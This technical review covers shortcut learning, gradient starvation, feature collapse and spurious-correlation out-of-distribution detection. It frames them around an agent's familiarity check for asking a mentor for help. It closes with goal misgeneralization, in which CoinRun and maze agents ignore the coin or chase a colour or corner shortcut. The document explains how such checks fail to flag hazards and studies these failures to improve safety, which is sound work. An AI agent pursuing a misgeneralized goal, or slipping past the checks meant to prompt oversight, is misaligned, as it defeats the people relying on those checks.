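Shah and colleagues measure a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces its decision boundary needs. A simple feature needs one straight cut to separate the classes, while a complex feature needs several because the classes alternate in bands along it. Five bands, for example, need four cuts. When they gave a network one simple feature and 249 banded ones, each sufficient to identify the class, it used only the simple one.

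The preference persisted even when it lowered accuracy. In another dataset, the simple feature was right at most 95% of the time, while every banded feature was right 100% of the time. Networks of six sizes relied on the simple feature and reached about 94% to 95% accuracy. They could learn the banded features too, and reached 100% once the simple one was removed.

Shah and colleagues warn that this may also defeat detectors based on logits or softmax probabilities. If replacing the truck leaves the logits unchanged, the softmax and energy scores stay the same too, even though the two halves no longer match. Ensembles, which average several independently trained networks, didn't remove the preference either. An agent that asks for help when an ensemble's networks disagree could therefore miss a hazard that they all ignore.

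These tests compared outputs, so they don't establish whether the network failed to represent the photograph or represented it but didn't use it in the final decision. But the same paper proves that, in a network with one hidden layer trained on a stylized dataset, the weights on the complex feature barely move from their random starting values.

### How one feature starves another

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for the stalling described above, in which a dominant feature uses up the training signal that other features need. One of its experiments brightened all the dog pictures in the training set and darkened all the cat pictures. The network then classified unaltered pictures by brightness alone.

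Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, derived conditions under which this happens. Let s₁ and s₂ be the strengths of two features in the training data, and z₂ the network's response to the second feature at the end of training. For a very wide network with two classes, in which the two features are slightly coupled and s₁ is larger than s₂, they prove that

dz₂ / d(s₁²) < 0

Making the dominant feature stronger thus leaves the trained network less responsive to the other.

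If starvation results from the network becoming confident too early, limiting its confidence should help. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this by replacing the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs. Their networks had to tell low digits from high ones in coloured images. Colour matched the label 80% to 90% of the time in training but 10% in the test. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so the best possible accuracy was 75%.

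Standard training reached 23.7% on the test and the new penalty 68.4%, compared with 73.0% for a network trained without colour. The network trained with the penalty still learned colour. Images that contained only colour misled both networks equally, but only the standard network was completely confident. With the penalty, a digit's shape could therefore outweigh the colour when both were present.

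The penalty also helped on celebrity photographs, where the task was to recognize blond hair and fewer than 1% of the training pictures showed blond men. Accuracy for that group rose from 40% to 83%, while average accuracy fell by about three percentage points. Pezeshki and colleagues used the test environment to tune the penalty for the coloured digits, so the digit result is better evidence for their explanation than for what a designer could achieve without knowing the shortcut.

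A network can come to rely on a feature as small as one pixel. In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) changed one pixel in each training picture, using the same position and colour for every picture in a class. A network trained on these pictures classified 15.6% of ordinary test pictures correctly, compared with 94.0% after training on unaltered pictures and 10% for guessing. A network first trained on ordinary pictures also generalized badly after further training on the altered ones, so starting with good features does not guarantee good decisions at the end of training. Images of the network's first layer suggest that it also extracted less of the pictures' content, though this is a visual impression rather than a measurement.

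### Different pictures, same encoding

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, looked for changes to a picture that should alter a network's output but don't. They built an invertible network, which turns a picture into an equally long list of numbers and can reconstruct the picture exactly from it. A few of the numbers serve as logits, and the rest don't affect the classification. The researchers combined the logits of one picture with the remaining numbers of another and ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second picture but had exactly the first picture's logits for all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

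An approximate version of this attack also worked on a standard, non-invertible network. Such a picture would get the same softmax and energy scores as the picture its logits were taken from, so both would count as equally familiar.

These constructed pictures are unlikely to occur by chance, but a planted shortcut produced a similar insensitivity without any search. Jacobsen and colleagues added a single pixel to images of digits and used its position to indicate the class. A standard network made no errors on the training images but misclassified 73.8% of test images without the pixel. When they used background textures as the shortcut and shuffled them for the test, the error rate was 87.8%.

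They explain this by splitting the information that a picture *x* carries about its label *y*. With *I* for information, *z* for the logits and *r* for the remaining numbers,

I(y; x) = I(y; z) + I(y; r | z)

The last term is the information about the label that the remaining numbers add once the logits are known. If the pixel identifies the class, the logits can carry all the information about the label, which makes the last term zero. Encoding the digit's shape in the logits would then not lower the cross-entropy loss any further.

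However, the network still kept information about the shape. A second classifier, trained on the numbers that the first one didn't use, was more accurate than the first. An invertible network can't discard information, so a distance that includes all its numbers could still reflect the change.

Ordinary networks can discard information. In feature collapse, they give clearly different inputs nearly the same representation. In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) studied this in networks whose representation feeds a Gaussian process, a statistical model that becomes less certain as an input moves away from the training examples. This resembles a familiarity check, and it fails if the network gives an unfamiliar input nearly the same representation as the training examples.

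One such model classified small photographs of animals and vehicles with 93.6% accuracy, but its AUROC for telling them from pictures of house numbers was 0.498, no better than chance. A model with a constraint that keeps different inputs apart reached 0.959. It also had a different architecture, which may explain part of the improvement. But a second method reached 0.876 with the first model's architecture, so the architecture alone doesn't explain the failure.

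The cause lies partly in how these models learn. Their training objective contains a complexity penalty,

log |K + σ²I|

where *K* is a table of similarities between the representations of all training examples, *I* is here the identity matrix, and σ² is the assumed noise. Once the model fits the data, it can still lower this penalty by making the representations more alike. In a two-dimensional illustration, the network squeezed the whole plane onto a line, and a point far from both classes landed on one of them.

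This derivation doesn't carry over directly to an ordinary classifier, which has no such penalty. But plain cross-entropy also has no term that prevents collapse. Distance-preserving networks, covered below in the tests of remedies, add a constraint to prevent it.

### Retraining only the last layer

Other experiments suggest that networks often keep the representation. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, used Waterbirds, a dataset of water birds and land birds pasted onto pictures of water or land. In the standard version, 95% of the training birds have the matching background, and the rarest combination of bird and background has only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination the network handles worst.

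Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network in the usual way, froze everything except its last layer, and fitted a new last layer to a small set of pictures in which all four combinations were equally common. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. This matched the best specialized methods, even though the frozen layers had been trained on the original, unbalanced data.

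In a separate test, they left the last layer alone and replaced the backgrounds with plain grey.

| Training birds on a matching background | Worst group, original backgrounds | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network trained without any birds on the wrong background could identify birds almost perfectly when the background was removed. It had learned usable features of the bird, but it gave more weight to the background.

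These networks were trained on ImageNet before Waterbirds, so some of what the retraining recovered about birds may predate their exposure to the shortcut.

They also trained networks from scratch on images like those of Shah and colleagues, with a simple digit on top and something harder below. When the top digit always matched the class during training, worst-group accuracy was 0%. A linear classifier could still identify the lower image from the network's representation with high accuracy if it showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it showed a car or truck. When the top digit was wrong in 1% of the training images, the linear classifier came close to the best possible accuracy in all three cases.

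Two further studies suggest that standard training often learns the intended feature about as well as specialized training does. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022), Izmailov and colleagues found that most of the advantage of group DRO, a method that gives extra weight during training to the groups the model does worst on, came from a better last layer rather than better features. *Empowering Graph Invariance Learning with Deep Spurious Infomax* (2024) reports a similar result for networks that classify graphs. After the final layers were retrained on balanced data, standard features did about as well as many specialized methods, but features from a form of self-supervised training, which uses no labels, did much worse and seemed to consist mostly of shortcuts.

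The separation isn't always clean. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) reproduced the Waterbirds result in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and then tested last-layer retraining on photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half the benign cases had coloured patches stuck to the skin, but none of the malignant cases did. Retraining raised accuracy on malignant lesions without patches from 64.4% to 85.8%, but lowered it on benign lesions without patches from 94.3% to 77.7%.

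Le and colleagues then examined individual entries of the representation. Some responded only to the lesion and some only to the patch. Others responded to the patch if there was one and otherwise to the lesion. A new last layer can change the weight given to one of these mixed entries, but it can't separate the lesion signal from the patch signal.

Retraining only the last layer also has a limited effect on whether a network relies on shape or texture. When the two conflict, a standard ImageNet network classifies images by shape 21.4% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0% by retraining the last layer on pictures with altered textures, whereas a network trained on such pictures from the beginning reached 81.4%.

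### Absent or underweighted

A familiarity check depends on whether the network gives different representations to two situations that differ only in the hazard, and whether that difference is large compared with the ordinary variation between harmless situations. If the representations are identical, the hazard-relevant feature is absent, and no distance computed from them can help. If they differ slightly, the feature is underweighted, and a distance that gives more weight to the direction in which they differ could help.

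The two cases correspond to the two error terms in the bound derived earlier, where the true distance is at most *c* times the computed distance plus δ. Suppose the representation is (b, 0.01 · z), where *b* describes the background and *z* is 1 if the hazard is present and 0 otherwise. Two states that differ only in the hazard are then 0.01 apart instead of 1. Here *c* is 100 and δ is 0, and multiplying the second entry by 100 restores the true distance. If the second entry is missing, as in the earlier toy case, the true distance can't be recovered from the representation.

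In practice the boundary is gradual. Suppose unrelated details make the second entry fluctuate with a standard deviation of 0.02, twice the shift the hazard causes. A classifier that uses only this entry would be right about 60% of the time when hazards and harmless states are equally common. Multiplying the entry by 100 wouldn't help, because it would magnify the fluctuations as much as the shift.

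Retraining the last layer changes the logits, and with them the softmax and energy scores, but it leaves the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distance scores unchanged because they are computed from the frozen representation. To improve those scores, a designer would have to use the new weights to decide which directions of the representation should count more in the distance. Finding those weights takes labelled examples of the hazard, which an agent that has never encountered it doesn't have.

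Researchers usually look for a missing feature with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on frozen representations to predict some property of the input. The linear classifier that read the lower halves of the images was one. If a probe succeeds, a weighted sum of the representation's entries reveals the property, at least for inputs like those in the probe's training data. The network may still not use the property, as the worst-group accuracy of 0% shows. Inputs that differ in the property may also have representations that are close together. In the example above, without the fluctuations, a probe would detect the hazard perfectly from the 0.01, but a nearest-neighbour check with a threshold of 0.05 would treat the hazardous state as familiar.

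A probe can succeed even if training didn't create the feature. Shah and colleagues cite work by Hermann and Lampinen in which probes could partly read some features from untrained networks. A linear probe can also fail when the information is present in a form it can't read. A more direct test would measure the distance between the representations of matched scenes, such as the same stretch of water with and without a boat, and compare it with the distances between representations of ordinary harmless scenes.

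The Waterbirds results and most of the results on two-part images support the view that networks learn the neglected feature but give it too little weight. The clearest support for the view that the feature is absent comes from images that pair a digit with a car or truck, where the digit always predicts the label in training. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) reports an experiment on a ten-class version of these images. The trained network relied mainly on the digit, and the way its weights changed suggested that it had also lost the random features it started with. If so, training may remove even a response to a hazard that the network had by chance.

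*Freeze then Train* (2022) offers a theoretical reason for such losses. In its analysis, standard training learns the intended features only if they are much less noisy than the shortcut. A shortcut that is never wrong in training has no noise, so the analysis predicts that the network won't learn the intended features. The probes that succeeded on digits and clothing suggest that this condition is too strict for some networks.

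Almost all of this evidence concerns features that predicted the right answer in training. The bird identified the class just as the background did, so learning to recognize it could do some good in reducing training error before the network came to rely on the background. Learning to recognize a hazard that never changed the right answer has no such benefit, so we can infer little about boats from high probe accuracy for birds. The evidence on unhelpful features is less encouraging. Shah and colleagues cite an experiment by Ortiz and colleagues in which standard training made networks insensitive to features that don't distinguish the classes. The overlap between cats and dogs in the experiment by Li and colleagues, described earlier, suggests the same effect.

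Pretraining on broad data could supply the missing incentive, because a feature that doesn't help a network steer past ducks may be essential for recognizing a thousand kinds of object. The Waterbirds networks, which started from ImageNet weights, may have benefited in this way. But in the one-pixel experiment, later training on a strong shortcut spoiled a network that had started out well, and the graph experiment suggests that training without labels doesn't guarantee the right features. All of these networks are small by 2026 standards. None of the experiments took a large pretrained model, trained it further on data without a hazard, and then measured the distance between its representations of the safe and the dangerous situation.

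## Image-classification experiments: novelty scores when the background misleads

Experiments on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection come closer to that measurement, although they use unknown classes rather than hazards. Researchers train a classifier on pictures with a misleading background, then check whether a detector flags pictures that contain the background without the object it usually appeared with in training. Ming and colleagues ran the first systematic test in 2021. Later studies agree that such pictures are generally harder to detect than other unfamiliar ones, but the error rates they report for the same dataset range from under 5% to about 90%.

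### A background of adjustable strength

Ming and colleagues treat a picture *x* as the product of two sets of features:

x = τ(v, b)

The invariant features *v*, such as beak, claws and plumage, make a bird a water bird. The environmental features *b* describe the setting, such as water, and τ is whatever process turns the features into pixels. A spurious out-of-distribution (OOD) input has the form τ(*v*′, *b*), where *v*′ comes from an unknown class and *b* is familiar. An ordinary OOD input has the form τ(*v*′, *b*′), so its setting is unfamiliar too.

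The experiment varies how well the background predicts the label. For Waterbirds, the strength of the correlation is

r = P(water | water bird) = P(land | land bird)

The background gives no information about the bird at r = 0.5, but at r = 0.9 a classifier that uses only the background is right nine times out of ten.

Ming and colleagues trained a small pretrained image network four times at each of three values of *r* and computed the energy score. Their spurious OOD inputs were photographs of water and land scenery. Their ordinary OOD inputs were pictures of house numbers and two collections of other scenes, and the results for these three sets are averaged here.

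| Correlation *r* | FPR95, spurious OOD | FPR95, ordinary OOD | AUROC, spurious OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.89% | 19.20% | 0.885 |
| 0.7 | 74.22% | 37.35% | 0.810 |
| 0.9 | 74.39% | 51.32% | 0.798 |

The paper concludes that a stronger correlation severely worsens detection, but the evidence for the spurious inputs in Waterbirds is weaker than this conclusion suggests. FPR95 rose by 14.5 points between r = 0.5 and r = 0.9, but the runs at each setting had a standard deviation of about 12 points, so the rise is only about 1.6 standard errors. Almost all of the rise occurred by r = 0.7. The effect on ordinary OOD inputs is clearer, since their error rate more than doubled. The shortcut apparently made the network worse at detecting unfamiliar pictures in general.

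Results on a second dataset, ColorMNIST, give firmer support. It has handwritten zeros and ones on coloured backgrounds, with red and purple tied to zero and green and pink tied to one. The spurious OOD inputs are other digits on the same colours. The probability that a digit appears on each of its two tied colours is *r*, so 0.25 means no correlation and 0.45 means that 90% of the zeros are on red or purple. FPR95 rose from 5.40% at r = 0.25 to 13.5% at 0.35 and 30.45% at 0.45, much more than the variation between runs.

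The third dataset, CelebA, contains photographs of celebrities. The classifier had to recognize grey hair. In the training set, about 83% of the grey-haired people were men, and about 83% of the others were women. Bald men served as the spurious OOD inputs because they share the misleading feature, being male, but have no hair. The classifier labelled 86.5% of them grey-haired, and FPR95 was 71.28%. Weakening the correlation from about 0.8 to 0.7 lowered FPR95 by only one point, which is within the noise.

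In the Waterbirds experiment at r = 0.5, the detector accepted almost 60% of the empty scenes. The background did not predict bird type in training, so a shortcut can't explain those errors. A more likely reason is that the classifier was trained only to distinguish two kinds of bird, not to detect whether a bird was present. Removing any correlation between background and bird type from the training data would not fix that problem.

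### One detector, two kinds of unfamiliar picture

Ming and colleagues then compared five novelty scores. Besides the softmax, energy and Mahalanobis scores, they included ODIN, a refinement of the softmax score, and a Gram-matrix score, which checks whether features occur together in their usual combinations. These are the FPR95 values for Waterbirds at r = 0.7:

| Novelty score | Ordinary OOD | Spurious OOD |
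|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 47.53% | 74.68% |
| ODIN | 34.06% | 77.25% |
| Energy | 37.35% | 74.22% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.80% | 69.35% |
| Gram matrix | 0.65% | 58.25% |

The Mahalanobis row contains an almost perfect result, 0.80%, and a poor one, 69.35%. Both come from the same training set-up, score and rule for setting the threshold, so a poor network or score alone does not explain the second result. The main difference is that the unfamiliar pictures shared a background with the training data in the second test but not in the first. An engineer who tested the detector only on house numbers and unrelated scenes would have approved it without finding this weakness.

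Improvement on ordinary OOD inputs also seems to be a poor predictor of improvement on spurious ones. In the table, replacing the softmax score with the Mahalanobis score cut the error rate by 46.73 percentage points on ordinary inputs but by only 5.33 points on spurious ones.

Mixing ordinary and spurious unfamiliar pictures can hide the problem. Suppose an agent is shown 10,000 unfamiliar pictures, 1% of them spurious. At the Mahalanobis rates, it would accept about 79 of the 9,900 ordinary pictures and 69 of the 100 spurious ones. The overall error rate would be only 1.5%, but almost half of the accepted pictures would be spurious.

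Zhang and Ranganath (2023) repeated the comparison in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection* and found the same general pattern with different numbers. The softmax score performed worse as the correlation grew, sometimes falling below chance. The Mahalanobis score changed little with the correlation but remained poor, and on Waterbirds it could be worse than the softmax score even when the correlation was strong.

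Zhang and Ranganath give several reasons why their numbers differ from those of Ming and colleagues. Their CelebA classifier recognized blond hair rather than grey. The Waterbirds results depend on the random seed used to paste the birds onto backgrounds. Ming and colleagues also combined features from all layers of the network, which requires some OOD data for tuning, whereas Zhang and Ranganath used only the last representation. The 0.80% therefore comes from a detector tuned with OOD data, which a familiarity check would not normally have.

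Zhang and Ranganath also suggest why the distance scores do poorly. A representation encodes the background as well as the object. For a spurious OOD input, the part that encodes the background matches the training data, so only the part that encodes the object can reveal that the input is OOD. A perfect model of the training representations would still detect the difference, but an imperfect one can miss it because the other entries match.

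As an invented example, suppose a representation has 512 independent entries, each with a standard deviation of 1 among familiar pictures, and the novelty score is the squared distance from their centre. An unknown object shifts one entry by 3. A detector that used only that entry would have an AUROC of 0.97 and an FPR95 of 15%. One that used all 512 would have an AUROC of about 0.58 and an FPR95 of about 91%, because random variation in the other entries swamps the shift.

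If an unfamiliar background shifted 50 more entries by the same amount, the second detector would catch almost every such picture. So a representation can retain the object and still produce the contrast in the Mahalanobis row. In the terms used earlier, the feature would be underweighted rather than absent.

### High confidence without a known object

Ming and colleagues also prove that spurious OOD inputs can receive arbitrarily high confidence. Their model has two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, and several training environments. The invariant features are normally distributed with mean y · μ and standard deviation σ, and the environmental features in environment *e* are normally distributed with mean y · mₑ and standard deviation sₑ.

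The proof starts by finding a shortcut that works in every training environment. If there are no more environments than environmental features, and the vectors mₑ are linearly independent, then there is a direction *p* of length one and a positive number β such that, for every environment,

p · mₑ / sₑ² = β

A background's position along *p*, t = p · b, is then equally good evidence for the label in every environment, so comparing the environments wouldn't expose the shortcut. The best classifier that uses both *v* and *t* gives *t* a constant weight of 2β.

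Now take an OOD input whose object features are orthogonal to μ, so they don't favour either class. They contribute nothing to the classifier's output. If the classes are equally common, what remains is

P(y = 1 | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2βt))

To obtain any confidence *c* between 0 and 1, it's enough to choose a background with

t = log(c / (1 − c)) / (2β)

With β = 1, a confidence of 99% requires t ≈ 2.3, and 99.99% requires t ≈ 4.6. The input's background alone can produce the same confidence as a real bird, even though the input contains nothing that belongs to either class.

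The theorem proves only that such inputs exist. How common they are depends on the strength of the shortcut, as a rough calculation shows, using the model but not taken from the paper. Suppose sₑ = 1 and the OOD inputs have the same backgrounds as the class y = 1. If β = 1, the values of *t* average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and about 10% of the inputs exceed the 99% confidence level. If β = 2, the average rises to 2 and the value of *t* needed for 99% confidence falls to about 1.15, so about 80% of the inputs exceed it.

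The proof concerns confidence, so it applies most directly to the softmax score and doesn't rule out a distance score that works. The representation still contains the unfamiliar object features, and the input lies away from both class centres in the direction of μ. A distance score that gave this direction enough weight could flag the input. In Ming and colleagues' plot of the CelebA representations, the bald men lay between the two classes with some overlap, so part of the group was separable.

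Every score fails if the representation contains only the shortcut. Drawing on earlier work, the paper gives a condition under which training could favour such a representation over one that uses only the object. For equally common classes, this happens when

β · sₑ > ‖μ‖ / σ

in every environment. In words, the background separates the two classes by more standard deviations than the object does. A classifier that looks only at the background then makes fewer errors in training than one that looks only at the bird.

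To check the theory in practice, Ming and colleagues tried five training methods meant to find features that work across environments. On Waterbirds at r = 0.7, their FPR95 was between 70.79% and 73.83%, compared with 74.22% for ordinary training. These differences are much smaller than the variation between runs. Zhang and Ranganath report better detection from training that breaks the link between background and label, but this requires someone to first identify the misleading feature or supply a stand-in for it, such as the border of the picture.

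### How much the representation could support

A distance score may perform poorly because the representation lacks the necessary information or because the score uses that information badly. To separate these possibilities, Li and colleagues used a linear oracle, a linear classifier trained to tell familiar representations from OOD ones. They trained one for each combination of four ImageNet-trained networks and three sets of OOD pictures, then tested it on pictures not used in training. The OOD sets were ImageNet-OOD, which contains classes that ImageNet's standard list leaves out; a collection of textures; and iNaturalist, which contains photographs of plants and animals.

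No ordinary detector can do this, since it has no examples of the OOD set. The oracle therefore estimates the best result that a detector could achieve with the same representation. Let A_M be the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score, A_S its AUROC after choosing the most useful directions with the help of the OOD data, and A_O the AUROC of the oracle. The total error then splits into three parts:

1 − A_M = (1 − A_O) + (A_S − A_M) + (A_O − A_S)

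The term 1 − A_O is the error from OOD pictures whose representations even the oracle can't distinguish from familiar ones. The term A_S − A_M is the error from irrelevant directions, and A_O − A_S covers everything else. With invented values of 0.75, 0.87 and 0.92 for A_M, A_S and A_O, these three terms would be 0.08, 0.12 and 0.05, for a total error of 0.25.

On the harder OOD sets, the oracle couldn't cleanly separate the two groups, so some of the error came from the representations. But choosing the right directions gained more than ten percentage points, which shows that weighting was also a large part of the problem. For the two transformer networks, weighting explained nearly all of the gap between the Mahalanobis score and the oracle.

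A designer can change the weights in a distance without retraining the network, but the best directions differ from one OOD set to another. With one of the transformers, the 32 directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of textures and iNaturalist pictures. A designer who prepares for one unfamiliar danger in this way may make the agent less sensitive to another.

The oracle gives a useful estimate of the best performance the representation allows, but not a proven limit, because the oracle is linear. Li and colleagues therefore go too far when they call its remaining error irreducible for any method that uses the representation. For example, if familiar pictures lie at −1 and +1 on a line and OOD pictures at 0, no linear rule on that line can rank the OOD pictures above both familiar groups, but the distance to the nearest group separates them perfectly. The bald men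 between the two CelebA classes show that this arrangement can occur at least partly in practice.

Detection can also fail without a misleading background. The network described earlier, trained on airplanes, cats and trucks with no planted shortcut, classified those three classes with 95% accuracy, but its Mahalanobis score barely changed when it was shown dogs. Another network, trained on cars and trucks, labelled dogs as trucks with the same confidence it had for real trucks. Removing every misleading background from the training data would not prevent such failures.

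Scores based on logits respond to uncertainty about the label, and they failed on both familiar and unfamiliar pictures. Many ImageNet pictures contain several objects, which can make the label uncertain. When Li and colleagues tested how well the scores separated such pictures from ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC fell to about 0.6. The networks were confident about pictures of stripes, however, and the scores detected those about as well as chance. An agent that used these scores would ask its mentor about crowded but familiar scenes and act alone in some unfamiliar ones.

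### Newer benchmarks and the case for the detectors

The most extensive comparison comes from Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They tested 12 detectors on five datasets with spurious OOD inputs, mainly using a standard pretrained network. Besides Waterbirds and CelebA, they used these three:

- UrbanCars has city and country cars, each usually shown with a matching background and a second matching object. The OOD inputs contain the background and the second object but no car.
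- Animals MetaCoCo has photographs of 26 kinds of animal in eight types of setting. Two kinds at a time serve as unknown classes.
- Spurious ImageNet has real photographs of misleading features without the object they usually accompany, such as a bird feeder without a hummingbird.

The SPROD detector represents each class by several average representations. It first computes one average per class, then finds training pictures that lie closer to the average of another class. These pictures often have an unusual background for their class, so SPROD gives them averages of their own. A new picture's novelty score is its distance to the nearest average.

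The table gives FPR95 for five of the 12 detectors.

| Novelty score | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars | Animals MetaCoCo | Spurious ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 87.9% | 98.7% | 97.3% | 83.8% | 74.1% |
| Energy | 89.2% | 98.6% | 95.5% | 84.8% | 76.3% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 49.2% | 96.0% | 39.0% | 93.0% | 90.5% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 4.8% | 94.4% | 42.5% | 79.9% | 70.4% |
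| SPROD | 4.7% | 93.7% | 19.0% | 70.1% | 58.0% |

Novelty scores can sometimes detect spurious OOD inputs. The nearest-neighbour score missed fewer than 5% of them on Waterbirds, even though 90% of the training birds had a matching background. But the same score missed 94.4% of the bald men in CelebA and 70.4% of the pictures in Spurious ImageNet. None of the 12 detectors did well on all five datasets, and even SPROD, the best on average, missed 49.1%.

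The good result on Waterbirds probably depends heavily on the pretrained network. When Zohrabi and colleagues trained the network further on Waterbirds, detection generally got worse, especially for scores that use the representation. This fits the training studies described earlier, in which a strong shortcut damaged features that a network already had. The 4.8% may therefore be too optimistic for an agent whose network learns from its own task. A designer could avoid some of the damage by computing the novelty score from a separate network that never trains on the task.

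The CelebA result needs more caution. Zohrabi and colleagues note that the dataset has many wrong labels. The test itself is also questionable, because its two classes are blond and not blond, and a bald man fits the second. A detector that accepts him as a familiar member of that class fails the test as designed, but it's hard to call this a mistake.

Spurious ImageNet avoids this ambiguity because its pictures don't contain the object that classifiers mistakenly report, as when they label a bird feeder a hummingbird. Its pictures are also ordinary photographs rather than birds pasted onto scenery. However, they were selected because classifiers consistently mislabel them, so the error rates describe hard cases and don't measure how often a garden camera would encounter one.

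Even on Waterbirds, error rates from different papers are hard to compare. Maximum Concept Matching, which compares pictures with written class names, has an FPR95 of 5.87% in its original paper. Two later papers that used it for comparison report 14.45% and 25.66%, according to the survey by Zohrabi and colleagues. A small difference between two detectors from separate papers therefore means little.

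Defenders of novelty scores can point to these good results and to many standard tests. Ming and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis score missed only 2.33% of the ordinary OOD inputs for CelebA and 0.04% for ColorMNIST. Li and colleagues, among the sharpest critics, accept that pretraining on many classes generally improves detection. If most unfamiliar inputs differ from the training data in several ways at once, a detector that responds to any one of them will usually be enough.

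That condition depends on where the system operates, and Zhang and Ranganath argue that it often fails because unusual and ordinary inputs tend to come from the same setting. In their example, a factory operator wants to detect defective products on the usual factory floor, not working products somewhere else. The autopilot's camera likewise always shows water, so nearly every unfamiliar object it meets will have a familiar background. For such a system, the spurious column in the table of five scores is closer to everyday use than the ordinary column.

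Newer kinds of model may still rely on the background as a shortcut. *SpurLens* (2025) asked several open-source multimodal language models, which accept both pictures and text, whether a Waterbirds picture contained a water bird. The background affected all of them, although none had been trained on the dataset. The paper acknowledges that the artificial look of the pasted pictures may also have caused errors. The test measured the models' answers rather than a novelty score, so it doesn't show whether a detector built on these models would miss the same pictures.

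### From a new class to a changed risk

These experiments measure whether a detector flags a new class. None of them involves a mentor, an action or any harm, so any conclusion about catastrophe risk is an inference. That inference is a large step in the Waterbirds test, where the spurious OOD inputs are pictures of scenery. An empty lake is about the safest scene for the autopilot, so it would be right to accept it as familiar and hold course. The 69.35% therefore measures how often the detector fails to detect that a bird is missing, not how often it would miss a boat.

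The usual metrics could even rank two detectors in the wrong order. Suppose a test contains 990 empty lakes and 10 lakes with a boat, all of which count as OOD. One detector accepts 690 of the empty lakes but flags every boat, so its error rate is 69%. Another flags every empty lake but accepts all 10 boats, so its error rate is 1%. The second detector scores better, even though the autopilot would hit every boat with it and would be safe with the first.

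The definition of a spurious OOD input also leaves out some dangerous scenes. A picture with a duck in the foreground and a boat behind it contains a known class, so it isn't an OOD input of this kind at all. A detector could flag every unknown class perfectly and still accept this picture. To include such cases, the model would need a third set of features for the hazard:

x = τ(v, b, h)

Here *h* can change while both the object and the background remain familiar. The experiments vary *v* and *b*, but the safety guarantee depends on whether the distance changes with *h*.

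Still, the results are relevant to safety because the agent's familiarity check would use the same kinds of score on the same kinds of representation. In Waterbirds, several scores barely changed when the bird was absent, even though recognizing it had helped in training. For the reasons given earlier, we can't expect them to change more for a hazard that never affected the labels.

A ferry might still produce an unusual representation, even in a network that never had to recognize ships, because it fills more of the picture than a duck does and has straight edges and bright paint. A small grey dinghy might not. To find out, researchers could extend the matched-scene test suggested earlier by asking a helmsman what he would do in each scene, then counting how often the check accepts a scene in which the borrowed action would cause a collision. Unlike FPR95, that count would measure the error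 that must be limited for the guarantee to hold.

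## Reinforcement and imitation learning experiments: agents that miss the change that matters

Researchers have used CoinRun, a simple video game, to count the mistakes that a familiarity check lets through when an agent can ask a mentor for help. The agent runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin. If the coin is always at the far right in training, the agent learns to run right and usually ignores a coin placed elsewhere. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such an agent would ask for help in time. None of the methods that a designer could use in practice clearly beat asking at random.

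### The agent that runs right

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained the original agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow. Each CoinRun level has its own layout of obstacles and enemies, and the agent starts at the left. Touching the coin earns 10 points and ends the level, and nothing else earns points. In training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall.

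Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places the agent could reach. The agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one only in training. Reaching the coin and running right had earned the same reward on every training level, just as shape and location had both separated the stars from the moons.

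Agents in other games also learned shortcuts. One agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze. When the maze contained a red line and a yellow gem instead, it went to the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned the colour rather than the shape. Another agent earned points by using keys to open chests, and in training there were twice as many chests as keys. When keys outnumbered chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it had no use for.

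The CoinRun agent's network has two outputs. The actor gives the probability of each action, and the critic estimates how much reward is still to come. Both use the same image-processing layers. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for images with and without a coin in view. The estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They also made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, yet the actor steered the agent straight through it all 114 times the agent got there.

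### Varying the coin's position

Langosco and colleagues found that the failure became much rarer when they placed the coin at random, rather than at the right-hand end, in just 2% of the training levels. Placing it at random in more levels reduced the failure further.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and a network with memory. Their agent also ignored the coin if the coin had always been at the end of the level in training. But an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere in the level.

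These agents had an incentive to represent the coin, because an agent that ignores it can reach the end of a level without earning any reward, and training corrects this. Rare exceptions to the shortcut had a similar effect in the experiments with two-part images described earlier.

A little variety in training isn't always enough to prevent a shortcut. In another maze game, the agent had to find a piece of cheese in the top right corner. Langosco and colleagues trained several agents with the cheese placed anywhere in a region around that corner, using a larger region for each new agent. The agents still used the corner as a shortcut unless the region was quite large.

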